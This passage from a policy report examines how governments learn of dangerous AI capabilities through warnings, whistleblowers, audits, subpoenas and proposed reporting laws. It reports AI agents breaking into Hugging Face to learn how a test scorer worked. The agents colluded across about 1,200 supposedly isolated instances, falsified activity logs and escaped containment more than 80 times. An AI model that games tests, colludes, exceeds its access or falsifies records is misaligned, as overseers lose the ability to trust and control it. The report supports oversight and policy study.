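Organizations can also prepare before they know which method will fail. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the episode has shifted attention to how easily an organization can replace one algorithm with another. A few months' warning may be enough if the organization's software allows a quick change, but if the algorithm is built into hardware, it may have to buy new equipment.

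### Where warnings stall

California's SB 53 can keep a warning from reaching the federal government. It lets Cal OES send the federal government reports of critical safety incidents, but doesn't expressly let it share the confidential summaries about internal use. Secrecy makes sense for a document that could help someone attack an AI company, but CISA might never see a summary that mentioned a new hacking ability. New York's law does allow the state to share such summaries with the federal government.

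A company can warn the federal government directly through several bodies, including CAISI, the NSA, CISA, the White House cyber office and the new clearinghouse. No published rule specifies which of them must tell the others, or how quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI say only that they told "the US government". In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues found that companies had no clear office for voluntary reports, and that no agency was clearly responsible for newer dangers, such as a model that deceives the people overseeing it. The government could therefore receive a report about such a danger without any agency being responsible for acting on it.

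Companies may hesitate to report. They told O'Brien and colleagues in interviews that they feared their trade secrets would leak. They were also unsure whether sharing test results with competitors would break antitrust law, which is one reason to have a public coordinator between them. A tester may also face legal trouble, for instance if a model works out classified nuclear information.

Once a warning is classified, officials can't show it to most of the people who would have to act on it. The NSA got around this in December by telling operators what to install without explaining what was wrong. This worked reasonably well because the replacement already existed and officials had recommended it for years. If a company discovered a new way of attacking power stations and nobody had a repair ready, general advice would be much less useful, because engineers would need the details to design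 a repair.

The NSA's vague announcement also caused confusion. It came two days after Anthropic's lattice paper, so Matishak and Martin could not tell whether it referred to the same research. But more detail would also have helped attackers. Even without details, a skilled cryptographer who hears that a weakness exists learns that it is worth searching for.

The NSA's next step may reduce the number of discoveries. The agency is considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research, according to two people cited in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the rules could require security clearances and let the agency see findings first, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026)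 likens the agency's efforts to a secret regulatory regime.

With a guaranteed first look, the NSA would no longer depend on companies' goodwill for warnings, and fewer people would know about each weakness. But a long pause would leave the remaining weaknesses for somebody else to find. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Other companies might also search less hard for weaknesses if they conclude that reporting a discovery puts their research at risk.

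Allies depend on what the United States chooses to tell them. Britain received the December finding through its close intelligence partnership with the United States. *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026) reports that the European Commission said the day after the American announcement that it shared the concern, and that German authorities did not rule out shortening their own deadlines. It is unclear from these reactions whether the Commission or the German authorities had seen the finding itself. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reports that European security officials and researchers now fear they will have to rely on American intelligence agencies to judge whether their systems are safe.

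Under Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act, the Commission and member states may exchange such confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary. The two sides must first have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality, and the exchange must respect international and trade agreements.

This route may not cover the bodies that would most need the warning. The article refers to "regulatory authorities", but UK AISI tests models without regulating them, and the NCSC is part of an intelligence agency. The Commission is also unlikely to have the information if the company has never offered the model in Europe. The article lets Europeans share what they know, but it doesn't require the US government to tell them anything in return.

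## Whistleblowers, auditors and investigators

Early warnings, regular reports and incident reports contain only what a company chose to put in them. To check them or learn what they leave out, a government needs someone else who has seen the evidence. That person may be an employee who comes forward, an outside auditor the company lets in, or an investigator who can legally demand records. Most of the evidence on how well these checks work comes from OpenAI's conduct after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

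### Whistleblowers under California's SB 53

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. The developer may not use a contract to prevent such a report or retaliate against the employee for making one.

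An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that their report probably contributed to it. The developer must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons. This helps employees because a company's motive is hard to prove. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch point out that almost nobody could prove that the dismissal was retaliation.

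Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company, update them every month on the investigation, and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed. The summary should give the first public indication of whether anyone uses this protection.

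SB 53's definition of a covered employee leaves out many of the people who might notice a dangerous capability first. Suppose a programmer whose job has nothing to do with safety is using an unreleased model to tidy up some code and sees that it has broken into a server. SB 53's special protection probably doesn't apply, because of the programmer's role. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but it mainly protects reports of suspected violations of law, and training a model that can hack isn't illegal. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

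The list of people employees can report to is also short. It doesn't include journalists, outside evaluators or Cal OES, the office that receives companies' confidential summaries and so would most need to know if one was incomplete. SB 53 therefore doesn't protect staff who tell a reporter that their company has a much more powerful unreleased model, as sources at Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026.

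Employees may also have a lot of money at stake. Sayidali and colleagues recall that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. SB 53 now bans contracts that would stop a covered employee from reporting to the authorities, but a promise not to criticize the company in public could still be lawful if it made an exception for such reports.

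### Federal proposals

Congress was still considering whistleblower bills in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged it to expand them. They stressed that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations, but the risks AI researchers worried about weren't illegal yet. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. The programmer in the example above would have a much better claim under this bill than under SB 53.

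Without such a law, many insiders have issued general warnings in public. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, according to Mission Local. In September 2026, senators called for AI rules in response to safety warnings from Anthropic researchers (Business Standard, *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, 2026). Officials can learn from such warnings that staff are worried, but they still need someone to tell them which models have which capabilities.

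### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. Details of the dispute became public on October 9, when the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and the company replied.

OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what information the researchers had mishandled.

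In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the researchers instead alleged that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers. They also worried that the company might retreat from a recent safety commitment, which OpenAI denied. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI models, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

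Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no further details. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the break-in, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that one of the three was OpenAI's point of contact with METR and with Redwood Research, an AI safety group that also took part in the investigation.

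The two accounts are partly compatible, because an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to tell it. Outsiders can't judge whether that happened without knowing what Korbak shared and what the rule said. But OpenAI's vagueness may discourage employees from cooperating with evaluators. They know the company dismissed a colleague over such contact, but the public explanation doesn't tell them what he did wrong, so the safest course is to share less. The three researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

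SB 53 might not help them much. All three could well be covered employees, but METR, a private nonprofit, isn't on the law's list of recipients. They would have a stronger claim if they had also warned their managers about a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, and if that warning had contributed to their dismissal.

Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, sees the dismissals as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so he isn't a neutral observer, but his concern applies directly to a White House agreement that companies had signed days earlier.

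### The White House accord and its auditors

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should have:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
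2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the control teams and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer applies during training, so it covers unreleased models, which is an advantage over rules that start when a model goes on sale. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found that outside checks of AI companies mostly concerned particular model capabilities and safeguards, and largely left out the risks of internal use.

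The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated an early version of the commitments before the companies met the president, according to a Semafor report that Duball cites. The companies therefore helped write the rules they are supposed to follow. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign the accord.

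The accord set no dates, but in December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

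A company can meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, because no date is set for the auditor to finish. The auditor may also have little to measure the company against at first, since the standards aren't due until a month after that deadline. OpenAI's Chris Lehane acknowledged after the signing that the companies would have to make their commitments more specific.

Under the terms made public so far, the auditors will report only to the company. The accord requires them to report to the board committee and names no government office to receive their findings. An auditor who discovered that an unreleased model could take over power stations would tell the directors, and the company would then decide whether to tell the government. A company's contract could allow the auditor to take urgent findings to officials, but neither the accord nor the December deadlines require this.

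The audits could still help a government indirectly. They should produce written reports, and an investigator who knows a report exists can demand it. The company might try to withhold it by having its lawyers commission the audit. A company that advertises its audits and then ignores their findings might also face a claim that it deceived the public, as California alleges OpenAI did about its safeguards.

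How much auditors find will depend on their access. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information auditors might see: policies and organization charts, internal reports and descriptions of controls, interviews and incident records, and technical material such as logs and code. An auditor with only the first two could confirm that a company has a rule for stopping a dangerous test, but would need the incident records and logs to find out whether anyone followed it. More access also raises the risk of a leak, so Gomez and colleagues suggest measures such as secure rooms and time limits.

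An audit of a model's behavior goes out of date faster than an audit of the company's management. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that rate, a company audited once a year would release about three models between audits, in addition to any it kept internal.

A law could require auditors to report to officials. OpenAI has endorsed a measure that would require outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Other proposals would go further by placing evaluators inside companies.

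### How the terms of access shaped the METR and Redwood inquiry

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in gives an idea of what auditors can achieve when the company sets the terms. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the company's terms in unusual detail.

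OpenAI limited the inquiry to events in the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. It said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to an internal store of software packages that day, and July 13 because the attack on Hugging Face ended then. The investigators were not supposed to check whether the claim about June 26 was true. The window covers less than a third of the eight weeks between OpenAI's first warning signs and its discovery that its agents were responsible. It leaves out the earlier misbehavior in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own network.

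The agreement contained seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, whether they hid what they did or worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed to their behavior. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of the company's investigation and repairs.

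Within these limits, Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. The investigators also found small-scale falsification of activity logs, which affected about 7% of the transcripts.

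The inquiry produced no comparable findings about OpenAI itself. It explained how one agent assigned work to hundreds of others, but not whether staff should have stopped the tests after the alert on June 27. A longer window would not have answered that question, because the alert was already inside the 18-day window and the company's response was off limits. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew and when was still an open question.

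Access to data also affected what the investigators understood. OpenAI originally invited them for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later invited them back twice and gave them a wider set, bringing the total to about 1,300. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages referred to a stage of a project. On the third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name, usually the main coordinator's. If the inquiry had ended after two days, as planned, their report could have gotten this important point wrong.

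Wijk and colleagues could not run the prototype that carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. They also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it. The agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the break-in. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the agents' analysis but could not rule them out.

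OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of its scope and terms. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in cases they mark. One marked case concerns how the company trained and used the prototype, which is what a government looking for undisclosed models would most want to know.

METR did not take payment for the work, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also needed to stay on good terms with AI companies, which put a subtler pressure on it. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but an investigator who could return without an invitation would have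 less reason to worry about how companies might react.

METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR also wants them to be able to run the models involved and analyze the training data. At OpenAI, METR's team could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the prototype, and the inquiry did not cover how the agents' behavior had arisen in training.

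### What a subpoena can demand

State attorneys general can require a company to answer questions it would rather avoid. On August 4, 2026, a group of them wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. Their letter cited press reports that monitoring had been disconnected in some earlier tests (State attorneys general, 2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* gives the number of states as 15.

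Alabama went further that month and issued a subpoena under its deceptive trade practices law. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests, several about subjects that OpenAI had excluded from METR's inquiry.

| Subject | METR and Redwood inquiry | Alabama's subpoena |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June 26 to July 13 | The July break-in, and any other unauthorized access by OpenAI's models |
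| When OpenAI noticed | Out of scope | All materials on its discovery or awareness of the break-in |
| Safeguards | Out of scope | A detailed description, with all related documents |
| The unreleased prototype | Basic facts, some of them removed | All materials relating to it |
| Safety concerns among staff | Not among the seven questions | The name of everyone who raised one about model testing, with all related documents |

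A subpoena also imposes formal requirements that a request does not. OpenAI had to preserve relevant documents, explain any it withheld as legally privileged, and add new ones as it found them. Alabama's demand for all materials about the prototype is especially relevant to detection because the answer could include test results for a model the company never meant to release.

The demand for names could help or harm whistleblowers. It would give investigators a list of witnesses who could say what the company knew. But those employees may have expected their complaints to stay internal, and others might hesitate to complain if they thought a state would get their names. It is unclear what OpenAI sent Alabama in reply.

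### California's inquiry and lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the break-in in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month, as his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) explains. He sued the company in San Francisco on November 16.

Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports the state's allegation that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office they had lost control of the company's agents more than 80 times during testing. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, describes the same allegation as more than 80 escapes from containment. The difference matters because a loss of control could be anything from an agent ignoring an instruction to one breaking into another company. Without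 a definition and a list of the cases, outsiders can't tell how many were serious.

California says it didn't get such a list and accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The state says OpenAI did send public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described some incidents in general terms (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

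OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' misbehavior. It pointed to its technical report, the independent report, its notices to affected organizations and its stronger safeguards. It also said that every major AI lab had identified the same problem and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out. In the statement as Smalley quotes it, OpenAI didn't directly address the number 80 or the complaint about the subpoena, though it said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to share information.

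The case rests on California's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Because Cal OES had decided that the break-in was not reportable under SB 53, Bonta would have had difficulty suing OpenAI for failing to report it. He wants the court to stop the practices, return money to people who lost it, and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A different way of counting violations could produce a much larger total, but an order to change how the company tests its models would probably matter more.

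The lawsuit also gives the state a stronger way to get information. If it survives OpenAI's objections, California's lawyers can question staff under oath and ask a judge to order the company to hand over documents. That could take months or years, and by then the models in question will be far behind the frontier.

### Federal inquiries

Federal investigators have made less visible progress. Duball cites late-September reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC can order companies to answer written questions under oath without first suspecting a violation. It could therefore ask every large developer for a list of its unreleased models and their test results without already knowing which models exist. It is unclear whether the FTC has asked for anything like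 this.

Congressional committees can subpoena records, but letters from individual senators and representatives can't compel a company to hand them over. Mission Local wrote in September that members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail". Hearings have produced some general information. Johnson notes that METR and similar groups told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. This helps legislators understand industry practice, but it doesn't identify a particular dangerous model.

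### What compulsion added to voluntary disclosure

California said its subpoena had produced less technical detail than OpenAI had already given voluntarily. The state received a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI had published its technical report and let METR's team read more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts. By September 30, it had also sent notices about misbehaving models to 100 outside organizations, according to Duball.

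The most important new fact from the state's inquiry is the number of incidents, which is more than 80. OpenAI's earlier disclosures described particular cases, so the public could not tell whether those were nearly all of the incidents or a small fraction. The total suggests a frequent problem, even if many of the cases were minor. It is unclear whether OpenAI gave the number in response to a subpoena or in a conversation with Bonta's office.

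This comparison somewhat understates how well compulsion works. Companies often take months to answer a broad subpoena, and California sued after seven weeks. The description of OpenAI's response also comes from its opponent in court. The investigations may have contributed to some of the voluntary disclosures. OpenAI announced its 100 notices after California had opened its inquiry, and a company that expects a subpoena has a reason to publish its own account first.

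Legal powers let the states choose their own questions, which METR's team could not do, but those powers have not yet produced full answers. The states also started late, opening their inquiries only after OpenAI had announced its role in the break-in on July 21. An attorney general could have demanded records about the prototype in June, when the company's agents were already getting around their restrictions, only if someone inside OpenAI had revealed that the model existed.

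## Arguments for and against compulsory reporting

California already requires large AI developers to report on models they use only internally, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. No federal law requires this. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, members of both parties in Congress and the policy group ARI proposed federal requirements that would give the government more information. The White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments.

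### The main proposals

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in early June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, goes through it clause by clause. Under the blueprint, developers would have to submit their most capable models to CAISI before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", a phrase that may leave out a research prototype like the one in the Hugging Face break-in. For internal models, the blueprint relies on private organizations, certified by CAISI, to make periodic assessments and send CAISI their findings.

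Anthropic published its own framework eight days later. Khan notes that it would let the government block or reverse a release that fails its tests. Developers would also publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. They would have to hire an independent evaluator, and Anthropic proposes rating and assigning evaluators so that companies can't pick the most lenient one.

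In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). In July they turned part of it into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that grow with a developer's size:

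- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when deploying it and tell a new Under Secretary of Commerce about critical safety incidents.
- Large developers must also write a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use. A developer is large if, over three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI.
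- Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, must also retain a licensed verifier, which can see unredacted records at any time. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California's SB 53 does. Under SB 53, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The bill drops that condition, so it would probably have covered the July break-in.

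On September 29, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Warner's bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers would give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, so senators never voted on the bill.

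ARI's October plan would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). This would help officials because much of a company's research happens out of their sight.

Anthropic's chief executive went further on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control of the overall pace of progress. The speed limit would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

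| Proposal | How officials might hear of a model that stays internal | Could the government stop a model? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | From a periodic outside assessment | No | Company proposal |
| Anthropic's June framework | From a six-monthly risk report, if it covers the model | Yes, at release | Company proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | From a report on internal use, or a verifier's referral | Yes, including internal use | In committee |
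| Warner's bill | Perhaps only after an incident | Possibly, through enforceable standards | Blocked on September 29 |

Neither bill has become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the House bill as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Warner promised to keep pushing his bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were also pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Cruz said he was still working with leaders of both parties on a bill about catastrophic risk, but Everett and Gold (2026) found in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks between the parties had stalled. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027, will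 lapse.

### The case for voluntary commitments

On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House accord. When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." The commitments offer a better argument, holding each company responsible for developing its technology safely and adding that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". On this view, companies should try out controls before Congress makes any compulsory, because a bad rule is harder to change than a bad company policy.

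Voluntary disclosure has also worked well at times. Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about weaknesses in widely used cryptography, though no known law required them to. After the July break-in, OpenAI published more technical detail than California says it got with a subpoena.

Senator Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor of Warner's bill, doubted that companies heading for the biggest stock market listings in history would put safety above their share price. Anthropic then went public on November 19, so investors now have a direct interest in how it reports bad news. The disclosures about cryptography and the break-in don't settle whether Schatz is right, because neither concerned an embarrassing discovery that no outsider knew about. The public has no record of how companies usually handle such discoveries, which is the main reason to make reporting compulsory.

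### Whether a duty to report discourages testing

Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty tied to risk assessments, like the one in SB 53, gives companies a reason to skip the assessments or do them less rigorously, unless the law sets minimum requirements. There is little evidence that companies would do this, because outsiders rarely learn when a company skips a test. Companies also have good reasons to test, since they want to know what they are selling and what their staff might be exposed to.

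The obvious remedy is a minimum testing duty, but testers may miss a capability if they make too little effort to elicit it. If a rule required only a "test for hacking", a company could comply by giving its model a few short attempts. A useful rule would also set the number of attempts, the budget for each and whether safeguards are off. Running a realistic test costs little compared with building one, so a public body could sensibly build some and share them.

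The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to assess whether each frontier model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, and to review the result when deciding whether to use the model internally. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. But each developer would still choose its own risk thresholds, unless the department's rules restricted that choice.

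Arnold and Llerena would also let companies combine and anonymize some reports, so that a company doesn't suffer for being the first to uncover a problem. This suits near misses and statistics about model behavior, but not urgent discoveries, where officials would need to know which company to call.

METR and others have argued that tying reports to launches encourages companies to rush their assessments just before release. Periodic reports avoid this and also cover models with no launch date. If Warner's 45-day rule had applied to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have had to give the board access by February 21, 2026, three days before its own staff got an early version, or delay the announcement. Neither the 45-day period nor the 30-day period in the June executive order would ever start for a model that stayed internal.

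Periodic reports can still come late. Under Anthropic's framework, a company could wait almost six months to mention a new model, so the framework would also need a rule requiring prompt updates, like the 14-day rule Maheshwari and colleagues propose. For incidents, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a fuller report later, so that staff don't have to stop containing a problem to write about it.

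### Whether the reports would attract spies

An office that collects reports from every leading developer would know which company has the most dangerous model, what that model can do and how well the company guards it. A spy who stole the report from the invented company Larkmoor, for example, would learn that six engineers can copy its model and that twelve testers have a version without safeguards, and would then know roughly how many people to look for.

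Government systems are not reliably secure. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system that held security assessments the law had required chemical plant owners to file. CISA found no sign that the hackers had taken any data. By September 2026, Roll Call was describing news of AI models breaking into government databases as increasingly common.

Companies already hold the information they would report, along with the models themselves, which are worth much more to a thief. Reporting adds one more place to attack, and the added risk depends on what the report contains. Officials could receive a short notice and read the sensitive parts at the company or in a secure room. Kolt and colleagues put information security first among the qualities a government recipient needs, and suggest sending different kinds of report to different agencies. A thief who broke into one agency would then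 get only some of the reports.

Strict secrecy can keep a report from the people who need it. Arnold and Llerena criticize state laws that limit how agencies share assessments of internal use, since those assessments may be the best source of information about threats to national security. One compromise is to share a report's conclusion widely but restrict access to the evidence. For example, CISA could learn that a model can take over a certain kind of network without learning who inside the company can copy the model.

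### Whether a government would use what it learns to attack

China's rules on software flaws offer the best test of this fear. Since September 2021, they have required makers of network products to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. Researchers may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. The government may therefore know about a flaw before a fix exists and before most foreign defenders know about it.

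Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2022) found that hackers based in China had used more previously unknown flaws over the preceding year, and said this probably reflected the new rules. *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traced how reports to the ministry could reach an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Neither finding proves that a particular attack began with a compulsory report. The increase is weak evidence by itself because Chinese hackers were also getting better for other reasons, but the route Cary and Del Rosso traced makes Microsoft's explanation much more plausible.

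The United States has also kept software flaws secret to use them in attacks. The NSA built a tool to exploit a serious flaw in Windows, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017. The WannaCry attack used it a month later and disrupted hospitals in Britain. American agencies have a process for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw, but they decide in secret.

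A report of an AI capability is less useful to an attacker than a report of a software flaw. A description of an unrepaired flaw may be enough to break into a computer, but a statement that a model is good at finding flaws doesn't give the reader the model. This difference no longer applies when the duty includes access to the model, as in Warner's bill and OpenAI's blueprint. An agency with 45 days of access could use the model to find flaws in a foreign government's software, or in software that Americans also use.

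A law could allow officials to use early access only for testing and defense, require a log of everything they do with the model, and make them report any software flaws they find to the software's maker. It could also give access to a civilian body with no part in espionage, such as CAISI. The current federal program makes it difficult to keep access separate from espionage, because the NSA's director sets the threshold for covered models, and the NSA both protects American networks and spies on foreign ones. Because the NSA's work is classified, outsiders could not check whether it kept to the limits, so inspectors and congressional committees with clearances would have to do so.

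### Cost and the charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or part of it, gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

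Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones. Khan calls the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint a "tollbooth" that a startup would reach just as it tried to join the frontier. The cost depends on where the threshold is set and who pays, and the blueprint doesn't settle either.

The FRONTIER Act sets thresholds, so the burden can be estimated. Suppose that audits and reports cost a developer $5 million a year, an invented figure. Over three years, that would be 1.5% of AI spending for a company that had just entered the large tier with $1 billion, and 0.15% for one that had spent $10 billion. The smaller company bears ten times the relative burden, as Sacks would predict, but a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can probably afford it. Rep. Obernolte's office makes a similar case in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, saying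 that the bill focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models.

The bill's revenue test has the same weakness as SB 53's. A startup that had spent $5 billion on AI but earned only $40 million over three years would not count as large, so it wouldn't have to report on its internal use.

Companies can also capture a regulator through the technical details. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI work with developers to design measures of progress toward AI that improves itself, and developers would supply some of the measurements. Khan argues that a neutral law based on the industry's own benchmarks is in effect an industry regime. CAISI would also have to hire people from the companies, because few others have the expertise. Khan's remedies include publishing the methods, having independent experts validate them, leaving the final decision to the public body, and barring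 former employees from cases about their old companies.

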